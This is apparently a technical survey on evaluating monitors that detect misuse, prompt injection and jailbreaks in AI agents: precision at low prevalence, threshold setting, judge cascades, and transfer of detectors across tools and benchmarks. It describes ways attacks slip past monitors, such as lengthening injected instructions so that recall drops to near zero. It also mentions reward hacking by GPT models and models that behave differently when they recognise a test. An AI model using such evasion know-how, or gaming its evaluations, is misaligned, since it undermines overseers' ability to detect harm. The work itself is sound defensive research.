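Wadhwa and Nath chose AUPRC because of class imbalance. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is the wrong reason to choose it. They proved that

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / A(t)

Both averages are taken over the scores t of the positive cases. F(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t, and A(t) is the share of all cases that score above t. AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those at high thresholds, where the detector flags few cases.

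For example, suppose a ranking has two positives, in 2nd and 101st place, each directly below a negative. Swapping the higher positive with the negative above it raises the precision there from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.25 to AUPRC. Swapping the lower positive with the negative above it raises the precision there from 2/101 to 2/100, which adds about 0.0001. Both swaps add the same amount to AUROC.

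McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC for comparing detectors when nobody knows how people will use them, and for uses where misses do serious harm. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and people act only on the top-ranked cases, as when chemists choose a few molecules to test. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

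They also warn that AUPRC can be unfair when misuse is more common in one group of users than in another. It tends to rise more with improvements for the group with more misuse, because that group's cases fill the top of the ranking. In simulations where the two groups had prevalences of 5% and 1%, using AUPRC to choose among random changes to the ranking reduced the AUROC within the group with 1% prevalence. On real datasets, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and clearer when they differed more.

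Their argument does not establish that AUROC is the better measure for detecting rare AI failures. A provider that can review few alerts acts only on the top of the ranking, and they recommend AUPRC for that situation. But AUPRC is unreliable with ten test positives because it can change a lot when one of them moves, as the example shows, and AUROC still counts thresholds too loose to use. Recall at a false-positive rate low enough for the provider to review every alert measures the share of failures it would catch more directly than either.

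### Setting a threshold from benign traffic

Providers rarely know how common misuse is, so they cannot reliably choose a threshold for a target precision, but they do know how many alerts their staff can read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore fixes a false-positive rate in advance and uses the scores of benign traces to find the threshold. If staff can read 1,000 false alerts from a million sessions, the threshold is the score that 0.1% of benign sessions reach. This method needs examples of misuse only to measure recall at that threshold.

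The benchmark has about 6,200 simulated agent traces covering prompt injection and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless individually. As a session unfolds, language-model judges rate how suspicious it looks from 1 to 10, and the trace's overall score is its highest rating. Pramod and colleagues report recall with at most 10% of benign traces flagged. They don't report F1, because the share of attacks is far higher in a benchmark than in real use.

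Even a 10% false positive rate is a lenient limit. At 0.1% prevalence, a judge with 95% recall at that rate would have a precision of less than 1%. It would also raise 99,900 false alerts per million sessions, which would overwhelm most review teams.

Staff also have to review true alerts, so a budget for false alerts doesn't cover their whole workload. In the earlier example, a 1% false-positive rate produces 9,990 false alerts and 10,890 alerts in total, a difference that staff could probably absorb. At a 0.09% rate, the 900 true alerts make the workload about double what it would be from false alerts alone.

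A threshold may not produce the intended false alarm rate on new traffic. Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on a tenth of the benign traces (only 58 traces for decomposition attacks) and measured the rate on the rest. For a target of 10%, the measured rates ranged from 1.3% to 13%, partly because many traces had tied scores.

The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of benign traffic. Pramod and colleagues created sessions in which a user works towards a harmful goal but the agent refuses before doing any harm. With most models, judges that rated the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions, even at thresholds that kept false alarms on ordinary benign traces within the 10% limit. A provider whose traffic includes many refused requests would therefore exceed its limit on false alarms unless it included such sessions when choosing the threshold.

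### When a judge's scores are too coarse

A judge that gives a single whole number from 1 to 10 offers at most ten thresholds, and none may give a false-alarm rate close to the budget. Pramod and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a quarter of the traces. When it rated the agent's actions for signs of a decomposition attack, a threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of benign traces and a threshold of 10 flagged none. Staying within the 10% budget meant using 10, which caught only 55% of attacks. Google's Gemma 4 caught 95% with the same prompt, although the two models' AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.946 and 0.953. Gemma's scores were averages of five answers, so they could fall between whole numbers.

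If more benign traces get the maximum score than the false-alarm budget allows, the judge has no usable threshold. In the prompt injection test, Gemma gave the maximum score to 63% of benign traces when its instructions were to judge the whole conversation. Every benign trace contained an injected instruction that the agent had ignored, and the injected instruction triggered the high scores. When Gemma's instructions were to judge only the agent's latest action, it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the budget.

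Gemma also had no usable threshold on decomposition attacks with any of the four prompts that included worked examples, because it gave the top score to 10% to 31% of benign traces. A developer who adds confirmed cases to a judge's prompt should therefore recheck the scores of benign traces. At a false-alarm budget of 2%, even the three main prompts failed in five of six combinations of prompt and attack type.

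Averaging several answers or using the model's probabilities for its next word gives finer scores. Neither method helps if the judge wrongly flags too many benign cases with certainty. The provider can then review a random sample of the tied cases, which keeps the workload within the number of cases it can review but misses some of the positives among them.

### Precision recalculated at 8% and 0.1%

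*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the precision formula to language models that predict whether an agent's plan will end in something unethical, given only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The test set is balanced because it consists of matched pairs of ethical and unethical plans, so the researchers recalculated each model's precision at a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests in public collections of chatbot conversations. They acknowledge that this figure is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave.

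The table gives their results for five models. The last column extends the calculation to 0.1% and is approximate.

| Model | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 32% | 45% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 89% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | Unclear |

The researchers called a model informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical plans and had a precision of at least 70% at 8% prevalence. No model met both conditions. Gemma3-27B had the highest F1 score on the balanced data, 0.839, apart from the model that had written the plans. It also had the lowest precision in the table, but its false alarms barely lowered its F1 score because the data was balanced. GPT-5.4 had a lower F1 score, 0.815, but would be much more useful to a team with little time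 for reviews.

GPT-5.4's perfect precision may not hold where unethical plans are rarer. It raised no false alarms on what appear to be about 1,000 ethical plans, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, its precision would be about 95% if 8% of plans were unethical, but only 19% if 0.1% were. One false alarm can also noticeably lower precision within any of the benchmark's five subject areas. GPT-5-mini's 93% precision on academic plans, for example, is consistent with a single false alarm among 200 ethical plans.

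### Down to one in a million

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated detectors at prevalences from one in 100 to one in a million. Positives and negatives each kept the same score distribution, so only prevalence changed. When the classes overlapped moderately, the threshold with the highest F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.99 as positives became rarer. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between labels and decisions, behaved almost identically.

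Some of that range is probably sampling noise, because the rarest settings had only 20 positives per simulation. The best threshold for balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged, does not depend on prevalence, yet it ranged from 0.24 to 0.60 in the simulations. The two score distributions imply that the F1-optimal threshold rises from about 0.62 at a prevalence of one in 100 to about 0.875 at one in a million, while recall at that threshold falls from about 54% to 5%. A threshold tuned for F1 therefore suits the prevalence of the test set and may be far too low or far too high for live traffic.

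Nikolopoulos also reports that AUROC approaches 1 and stops distinguishing between detectors as events become rarer. The simulation does not support this, because AUROC cannot depend on prevalence when the score distributions are fixed. The analysis omitted AUROC for samples of a million cases or more, including the settings with the rarest events.

As a replacement, Nikolopoulos proposes a family of measures, such as R / (αF + 1 − α), where α expresses how much the user minds false alarms. The best threshold for this measure doesn't depend on prevalence, so the number of false alerts per real case grows as cases become rarer. With α = 0.5, the average threshold in the moderate setting was 0.39, at which the detector flags about 8% of negatives. At one positive in a million, that is roughly 80,000 false alerts for each real case. The method makes sense only if missing an event becomes more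 harmful as the event becomes rarer, which Nikolopoulos assumes. If the harm from misses and false alarms stays fixed, the threshold should rise as events become rarer.

### What a false alert and a miss cost

With fixed costs, the average loss per case is

L = π·(1 − R)·C_miss + (1 − π)·F·C_false

where C_miss is the cost of a missed positive and C_false the cost of a false alert. Take the million sessions again, with a false alert costing $10 of an analyst's time, and compare two thresholds:

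| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.09% |
| Precision | 8% | 40% |
| Missed cases | 100 | 400 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | 899 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $100 | $109,900 | $48,990 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $2,000 | $299,900 | $808,990 |

The stricter threshold has five times the precision, but it is cheaper only if a miss costs less than about $300. A precision of 8% can be acceptable for serious harms if the provider has enough analysts to read the alerts.

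Some harms of monitoring are harder to measure in dollars. Pramod and colleagues point out that monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that false alarms interrupt harmless sessions or expose them to human reviewers. If a detector blocks sessions automatically, every false alarm disrupts a user, so its threshold should usually be stricter than that of a detector that only refers cases to analysts.

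Low precision can also make analysts miss more of the true alerts, because people miss more positives when positives are rare, as in the blood-cell experiment. If analysts missed half of the 900 true alerts, the provider would catch 450 cases instead of 900, and the loss formula would understate the loss from a loose threshold.

### Adding a slower check

A second detector can remove many false alerts before anyone reads them. Suppose an activation probe screens the million sessions, and its 10,890 alerts go to a language-model judge that confirms 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The judge passes on 855 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so precision rises from 8% to 63%. Combined recall is 85.5%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.05%. A 5% false-positive rate is good enough for the judge because 8% of the sessions it reads are positive, compared with 0.1% of all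 sessions.

The arrangement also saves compute. Pramod and colleagues note that if a judge rereads the conversation at every new message, the compute it uses grows with the square of the number of messages. In a session of 70 messages with 100 tokens each, it would process 248,500 tokens, compared with 7,000 for a single reading. In the example, the judge runs on only 1.1% of sessions. Google has tested a cascade of this kind for Gemini.

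The judge cannot catch positives that the probe misses, so the provider may want to loosen the probe's threshold. If the probe caught 97% of positives and flagged 5% of negatives, the combined recall would be 92%. The judge would read about five times as many sessions, and precision would fall to 27%.

These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. The probe's false alerts are the harmless sessions that most resemble misuse, so the judge will probably misclassify them more often than ordinary traffic. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alerts instead of 5%, precision in the original example would fall from 63% to 30%. Developers should therefore measure the judge's false-positive rate on a random sample of the probe's alerts.

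A slow check may also finish too late. In the benchmark's prompt injection traces, the period from when the agent first commits to the harmful action until it carries it out typically covers only two messages. The provider must either hold the action until the judge finishes, which also delays the harmless sessions that the probe flagged, or accept that the judge will often detect the harm only after it has happened.

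## Transfer to new tools, domains and benchmarks

The precision formula uses fixed values for a detector's recall and false-positive rate, but both can change on cases unlike its training data. A developer may not notice a change in recall if the new setting has too few confirmed positives to measure it.

### What can change

A detector trained on hijacked sessions of an office agent that reads email and arranges meetings may later face different conditions. Attackers may reword their planted instructions, the developer may give the agent new tools, such as one for payments, and users may set tasks that the training data did not cover. The developer may also install the detector in another domain, such as a hospital's booking system. Real positives may differ from those in training because of how they arise. If a language model wrote the training cases, for example, they may share stylistic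 patterns that real hijacked sessions lack.

Such changes can damage the detector's ranking, its threshold or both. Suppose that harmless sessions score between 1 and 3, hijacked ones score between 4 and 6, and the threshold is 3.5. If every score rises by 3 in the new application, the AUROC is still 1, but the detector flags every session until the threshold is raised to 6.5. If instead harmless and hijacked sessions both score anywhere between 1 and 6, no threshold can separate them.

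Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found both problems in detectors that read a model's internal signals. They tested 12 families of jailbreak, including SAA, which wraps a harmful request in a template and adds a string of text. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK ranked SAA jailbreaks above harmless prompts (AUROC 0.942), yet caught only 11% of them when it flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 7.6% it caught them all, so the ones it had missed scored just below the first threshold. On Llama-3, another detector, HiddenDetect, ranked most SAA jailbreaks below harmless prompts (AUROC 0.090), so lowering its threshold would have mainly added false alarms.

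### An audit and a test of hijacked-agent detectors

Abbasi and colleagues ran the most thorough test of transfer for agent monitors. They first audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks made up a high share of the test sets, 16% to 86%, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a threshold-free measure, six had no test on a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some detectors.

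The researchers ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift, generated by a Llama model, has 5,536 hijacked traces, 4,000 benign ones, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless traces that resemble hijacks. Its five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medical) use 103 tools, and no two domains share a tool. AgentDojo is a simulated environment in which real models work as office, banking, travel and Slack agents while attackers plant instructions in their data. Its recorded runs supplied 2,294 traces in which the attacker's goal was reached and 392 without an attack.

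They trained five detectors on AgentDrift. One, a step-embedding detector, embeds the text of each step and scores the sequence with a small network. The table describes the other four and gives their results on held-out AgentDrift traces. Each detector's threshold was fixed before testing at the score that 80% of the training hijacks reach.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
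|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ten features, such as trace length and average length of tool results | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 0.054 |
| Combined | The same features plus a count of calls to each tool | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 0.076 |
| Recurrent network | The same features plus the sequence of tool names | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Word-based | All text in the trace | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 0.771 |

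The combined detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision is 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. The recurrent network ranks better, but it missed its 80% recall target even on familiar data.

Precision also depends on the mix of negatives. The combined detector flagged 12% of benign traces, 22% of failed attacks and 39% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all negatives were benign and 0.039 if all were hard. The figure of 0.076 applies to a mixture in which 27% of the negatives are hard. Precision would probably be closer to 0.039 for a provider whose users often ask for unusual transfers or mass deletions.

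### When the tools are new

On 35 tasks that did not appear in training, no detector's AUROC clearly changed, probably because all tasks in a domain use the same tools.

Unfamiliar tools did much more. Abbasi and colleagues hid a random share of the tool names at test time and measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls whose tool the detector knew from training. With all names hidden, the order of the detectors reversed:

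| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Recurrent network with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The change was gradual. At 48% coverage, the combined detector scored 0.825, slightly below the behaviour detector. A developer who chose the detector that scored best on familiar tools would therefore no longer have the best one once about half the tools were new.

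The cause was inputs unlike any in training. If the combined detector has no feature for any of the tools in a trace, all its tool counts are zero. The fitted weights then add the same constant, between 1.65 and 1.90, to the log-odds of an attack for every such trace, which multiplies the odds by five to seven. The constant does not change how these traces rank against each other, but it pushes many more of them over the threshold. Their ranking depends only on the behavioural features, whose weights are worse than the behaviour detector's because training fitted them to work together with the tool counts.

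The recurrent network represents any unknown tool by a special token. No training trace contained this token, so the network was not trained to handle it. In held-out domains, the tool names alone raised the average score of harmless traces by 6.5 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary test.

The researchers fixed this with dropout, which here means randomly hiding tool names during training. For the recurrent network, each name had a 20% chance of being replaced by the unknown token. For the combined detector, they added a copy of the training set with every tool count set to zero. Dropout removed the recurrent network's reversal without lowering its AUROC on familiar tools, and left the combined detector almost tied with the behaviour detector.

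The detectors had no information about what the new tools do. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one whole domain at a time, the recurrent network with dropout had AUROCs of 0.747 to 0.870, still slightly below the behaviour detector's in every domain. AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. A similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined and behaviour detectors.

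The step-embedding detector has no special input for unknown tools, because it reads a tool's name as ordinary text. It ranked traces well in the left-out domains, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.959, but its threshold did not transfer. The threshold was too low in three domains, where the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% (medical), 4.9% (coding) and 10.6% (web browsing). It was too high in banking and email, where recall fell to 35% and 62%. Moving the threshold in the same direction for every domain would not have corrected both problems.

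Abbasi and colleagues also found that the behaviour detector relied heavily on the average length of tool results, which an attacker partly controls. When they added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the combined detector's recall fell from 77% to 3% and the recurrent network's from 68% to 0%. They did not test whether agents would still obey the longer instructions.

### From one benchmark to another

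The move from AgentDrift to AgentDojo changes the tools, the tasks, the source of the traces, the attacks and the definition of a hijack. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. For comparison, the researchers also trained each detector on AgentDojo and tested it on other user tasks from the same benchmark. The table gives the AUROC on AgentDojo.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
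|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-based | 0.520 | 0.996 |

After training on AgentDrift, every detector performed at about chance when ranking AgentDojo traces. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of benign traces and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The second column shows that most of these detectors can learn the task from suitable examples, although the behaviour features are fairly weak on AgentDojo even then.

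The word-based detector's near-perfect scores on both benchmarks suggest shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that separates the classes in its training data but is not what the developer wants to detect. In AgentDrift, each category of trace has its own generator template. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training traces and 85% of failed attacks, but in only 5% of hijacks and no hard negatives. Deleting all digits hardly changed the AUROC, which means that many other words carried the same information.

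The attacks in AgentDojo use a few fixed phrases. Five of them occur in 99.6% of hijacked traces and in no benign trace, and a rule based on them has an AUROC of 0.998. They also occur in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detects planted instructions, whether or not the agent obeyed them.

Both causes are plausible, but we cannot tell from the study how much each of the many differences between the benchmarks contributed to the failure. Transfer can be much better when less changes. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that a prompt-injection detector trained on four domains, including coding and shopping, kept its performance on four others, including messaging and web browsing. Its error rates were slightly higher in one of two tests on a separate benchmark. All eight domains came from one benchmark, so they may share features that separate benchmarks would not.

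### AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither

AlignmentCheck transferred much better. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as an experimental part of Meta's open-source security software for agents. It prompts a large language model, with a few worked examples, to judge an agent's reasoning and actions. In Abbasi and colleagues' version, the model sees the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It sees tool names and arguments but not tool results, so it never reads the instruction planted there. The monitor flags a trace if the model flags any step.

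The researchers ran the prompt on the open model Llama 3.3 70B and on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger commercial one.

| Model and benchmark | AUROC | Hijacks flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 0.096 |
| Sonnet on AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 4% | 0.320 |
| Llama on AgentDrift | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 0.073 |
| Sonnet on AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 0.054 |

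With Llama, about nine in ten alerts would be false at a 2% attack rate, despite its good ranking. Sonnet's precision was much better on AgentDojo, but the estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591) because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 benign traces. Some of those were refusals, which count as flags. On AgentDrift, Sonnet's precision was worse than Llama's, so a stronger model did not reliably solve the false-alert problem.

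Sonnet was also better at telling failed attacks from successful ones. It flagged 6% of AgentDojo's failed attacks, while Llama flagged 21% and the word-based detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 31%.

A likely reason for the good transfer is that AlignmentCheck checks whether an action serves the user, a criterion that means the same thing in both benchmarks, but the study's design cannot confirm this. The AgentDojo result may be optimistic because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on that benchmark, and Llama may have had an advantage on AgentDrift because a Llama model wrote those traces. The monitor also relies on informative tool names, and hiding them lowered Llama's AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765.

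Other prompted monitors may not transfer as well, because the wording of the prompt has a large effect. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, and the share of prompt injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The judge caught 93% when prompted to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

### What injection probes learn

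Activation probes can also learn shortcuts. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on a model that operates websites from screenshots. The probe distinguished clean screenshots from those containing an attacker's banner with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the instruction in the banner with scrambled text, and the probe's AUROC for distinguishing real attack banners from scrambled ones was 0.489, about chance. The estimate is rough because there were only 20 of each, but it suggests that the probe had mostly learned to detect banners.

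*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) extended this check to six open models working as text agents in AgentDojo, with about 23,000 runs per model. The probe scores each moment just before the agent acts, and a moment is positive if the agent has just read planted text. The standard method takes its negatives from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they also differ from the positives in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read.

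Those differences are almost enough to pass the usual test. A logistic regression on seven numbers, including the step number and the length of the latest tool result, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model's activations or the text.

Kale and Vishwanath built closely matched test cases. In a banking example, the agent opens a bill with a planted instruction to send money to the attacker, written in a formatted block and signed with the user's name. The clean version is the same moment in a run without the planted text. The look-alike version keeps the formatted block but replaces the demand with a notice that a meeting has moved. They also tested the attacker's demand without its formatting, and harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

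They then added clean twins, look-alikes, unformatted attacks and other moments from clean runs to the training data. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models at the default probability threshold of 0.5. For the "new" columns, they trained the probe on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested it on the other two.

| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new |
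|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe flagged most harmless cases, even in applications it was trained on. Retraining removed most of these false alarms, and the improvement carried over to new applications. Detection transferred less well. The retrained probe's scores were lower overall in new applications, so it missed 42% of the unformatted attacks.

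For most models, the missed attacks were mainly ones the agent ignored. With a stricter threshold, chosen to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the retrained probe caught a median 82% of the attacks that fooled the agent in new applications, and the standard probe caught 80%. At that threshold, the standard probe flagged 52% of look-alikes and the retrained probe flagged 12%.

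The effect of retraining also depended on the model. At a threshold that allowed flagging 5% of clean twins in new applications, retraining raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 59% to 54% for Nemotron-Nano-9B. Training on three applications instead of two did not improve detection in the fourth.

A developer can easily collect the useful negatives by running the agent on the same tasks without an attack. In a separate test on familiar applications, adding such clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45%. Look-alikes were also necessary, because clean twins barely reduced false alarms on formatted text.

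Training on matched pairs has also worked for web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) pairs 38,675 pages containing injections with control pages. Small detectors trained on such pairs wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of harmless pages in its text tests, while GPT-5.5, given only a prompt, flagged 19% to 21%.

### Moving the threshold without labels

A developer with no positive examples from a new setting can still adjust the threshold using that setting's normal traffic. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's normal tool results. This helped most for a simple classifier that reads only the words of the latest tool result. Trained on the matched data, the classifier ranked attacks above clean twins almost perfectly in new applications (AUROC 0.99), but with the threshold from the training applications it caught only 38% of the attacks that fooled the agent. With the new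 threshold it caught 87%.

For the retrained probe, the new threshold reduced recall from 82% to 74%, but it also cut the number of results sent for a second check from 37,000 to 21,000 per million. The method assumes that nearly all the traffic used to set the threshold is harmless. If 1% of that traffic were attacks and the detector ranked them all at the top, a threshold that flagged 1% of the traffic would flag only attacks. If the detector ranked even a few harmless results above some of the attacks, the threshold would miss attacks.

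Recalibration can keep the number of alerts low, but it helps less when the ranking has also deteriorated and hijacks no longer get the highest scores. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled traces from each left-out domain and set the threshold to flag the same share as on familiar data. The combined detector's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, still above the 19% it had on familiar tools. At 2% prevalence, the recurrent network's recall would have fallen to 12–27%.

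Tehabsim and colleagues found the same tradeoff for jailbreaks. They set MTK's threshold on 200 written instructions to give a 5% false-positive rate, but on Llama-2 MTK flagged 24% of real users' harmless prompts. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but the average share of jailbreaks caught across the 12 families fell from 97% to 57%, which means much of the earlier recall came from flagging too many prompts.

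Some label-free corrections cannot fix a threshold that works poorly on a new benchmark. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, one probe's accuracy was 14% with its original threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen on that benchmark. Temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant to make probabilities more realistic, cannot help at a fixed threshold because it moves no case across the threshold. Methods that estimate the new prevalence from the share of cases flagged also fail, because the faulty threshold determines that share.

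### What a few labelled examples can repair

If a detector still ranks failures well in a new domain, a few labels may be enough to reset its threshold. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's activations lie from those of responses that follow a company's rules. They calibrated the detector mostly on single exchanges, then tested it on 50 traces of an airline service agent, half of which broke the rules. The AUROC was 0.87, but the F1 score was only 0.67, the same as flagging every trace would give. Resetting the threshold with 2 labelled traces raised F1 to 0.79. It reached 0.84 with 10 traces and 0.86 with 14, then levelled off.

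This is encouraging for a developer with ten confirmed cases, but the test was small and balanced. The threshold was also chosen for a good balance of errors, not for the very low false-positive rates that rare failures require.

If the ranking has failed, the detector needs new training data or different features. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors recovered on AgentDojo after training on most of its 2,686 traces, but the study does not show how well they would do with only ten traces. Training on target examples also won't help much if the features contain too little information. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compared two detectors that use a model's attention, its internal weighting of different parts of the text. On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker had an average AUROC of 0.57 after training on synthetic data and 0.62 after training on AgentDojo itself.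 AttnDA reached 0.94 with the same AgentDojo training. A more flexible version came close to 1.0 on familiar data but transferred poorly.

General-purpose remedies have also helped little. Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a probe transfer to unseen datasets, including reweighting examples and removing the directions in the activations that reveal a prompt's source. Their effects on overall accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing those directions raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, which suggests that some of the directions also help to identify attacks.

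*WAInjectBench* (2025) found that detectors trained on a particular injection against web agents often caught others of the same kind but generalised poorly to other kinds. Most of the combinations it tested had zero recall on other attacks.

New reference examples can lower recall for other attacks, as they did in Hindy and colleagues' network tests. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts resembling SAA jailbreaks, resetting the threshold after each change to keep false alarms at 5%. On Llama-3, recall for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, recall for SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and average recall for the other families fell from 47% to 10%. Developers who add cases to a reference set should therefore measure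 recall again on every earlier kind of attack.

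## Curated benchmarks and live traffic

Even the hardest transfer tests use labelled cases. Live traffic has almost no labels, and it differs from benchmarks in other ways that affect how well a detector works.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmark builders choose what share of their cases are positive. That share was at least 16% in the evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, far higher than a provider is likely to see in live traffic. Builders also choose which cases to include. OpenAI tests its models on mental health conversations picked because they are likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

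Benchmark cases are usually short and clean. OpenAI notes that signs of risk in real conversations can be subtle, spread over several messages, or buried in ordinary talk.

A benchmark also covers only a fixed list of harms. "Calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, was new in GPT-5.1, so a test suite written for earlier models would not have tested for it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an audit of realistic conversations would have found it before release. They add that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so a benchmark may reveal fewer failures than real use, or different ones.

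Finally, the attacks in most benchmarks are fixed. A real attacker whose first prompt fails can reword it and try again.

### How often failures occur in real use

AI companies have published some estimates of how common particular problems are. Most come from running a language-model grader over a large sample of conversations and counting the flags. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and had GPT-5 Thinking check the last reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

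| Event | Estimated rate | Share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Messages | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | Messages | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | Under 0.1% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
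| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 | 0.035% | Replies | Williams and colleagues |

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Anthropic puts severe cases at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain.

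None of these figures includes jailbreaks or hijacked agents. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, programming tools, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. People planning misuse have good reason to use one of those channels, so such a sample would probably understate deliberate misuse.

The graders' own mistakes matter a great deal at such low rates. If a grader has recall R and false-positive rate F, the share of cases it flags is

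q = πR + (1 − π)F

and the true prevalence is

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

If a grader flags 0.05% of messages, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.04%, the true prevalence is about 0.011%, less than a quarter of the measured rate. Measuring the false-positive rate this precisely takes tens of thousands of labelled negatives. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

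The sample size also limits which failures a company can detect. In OpenAI's experiments, the method of Williams and colleagues could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. About 37% of random samples of 200,000 messages would contain no example of a failure that occurs at that rate.

### Why nobody can read recall off live traffic

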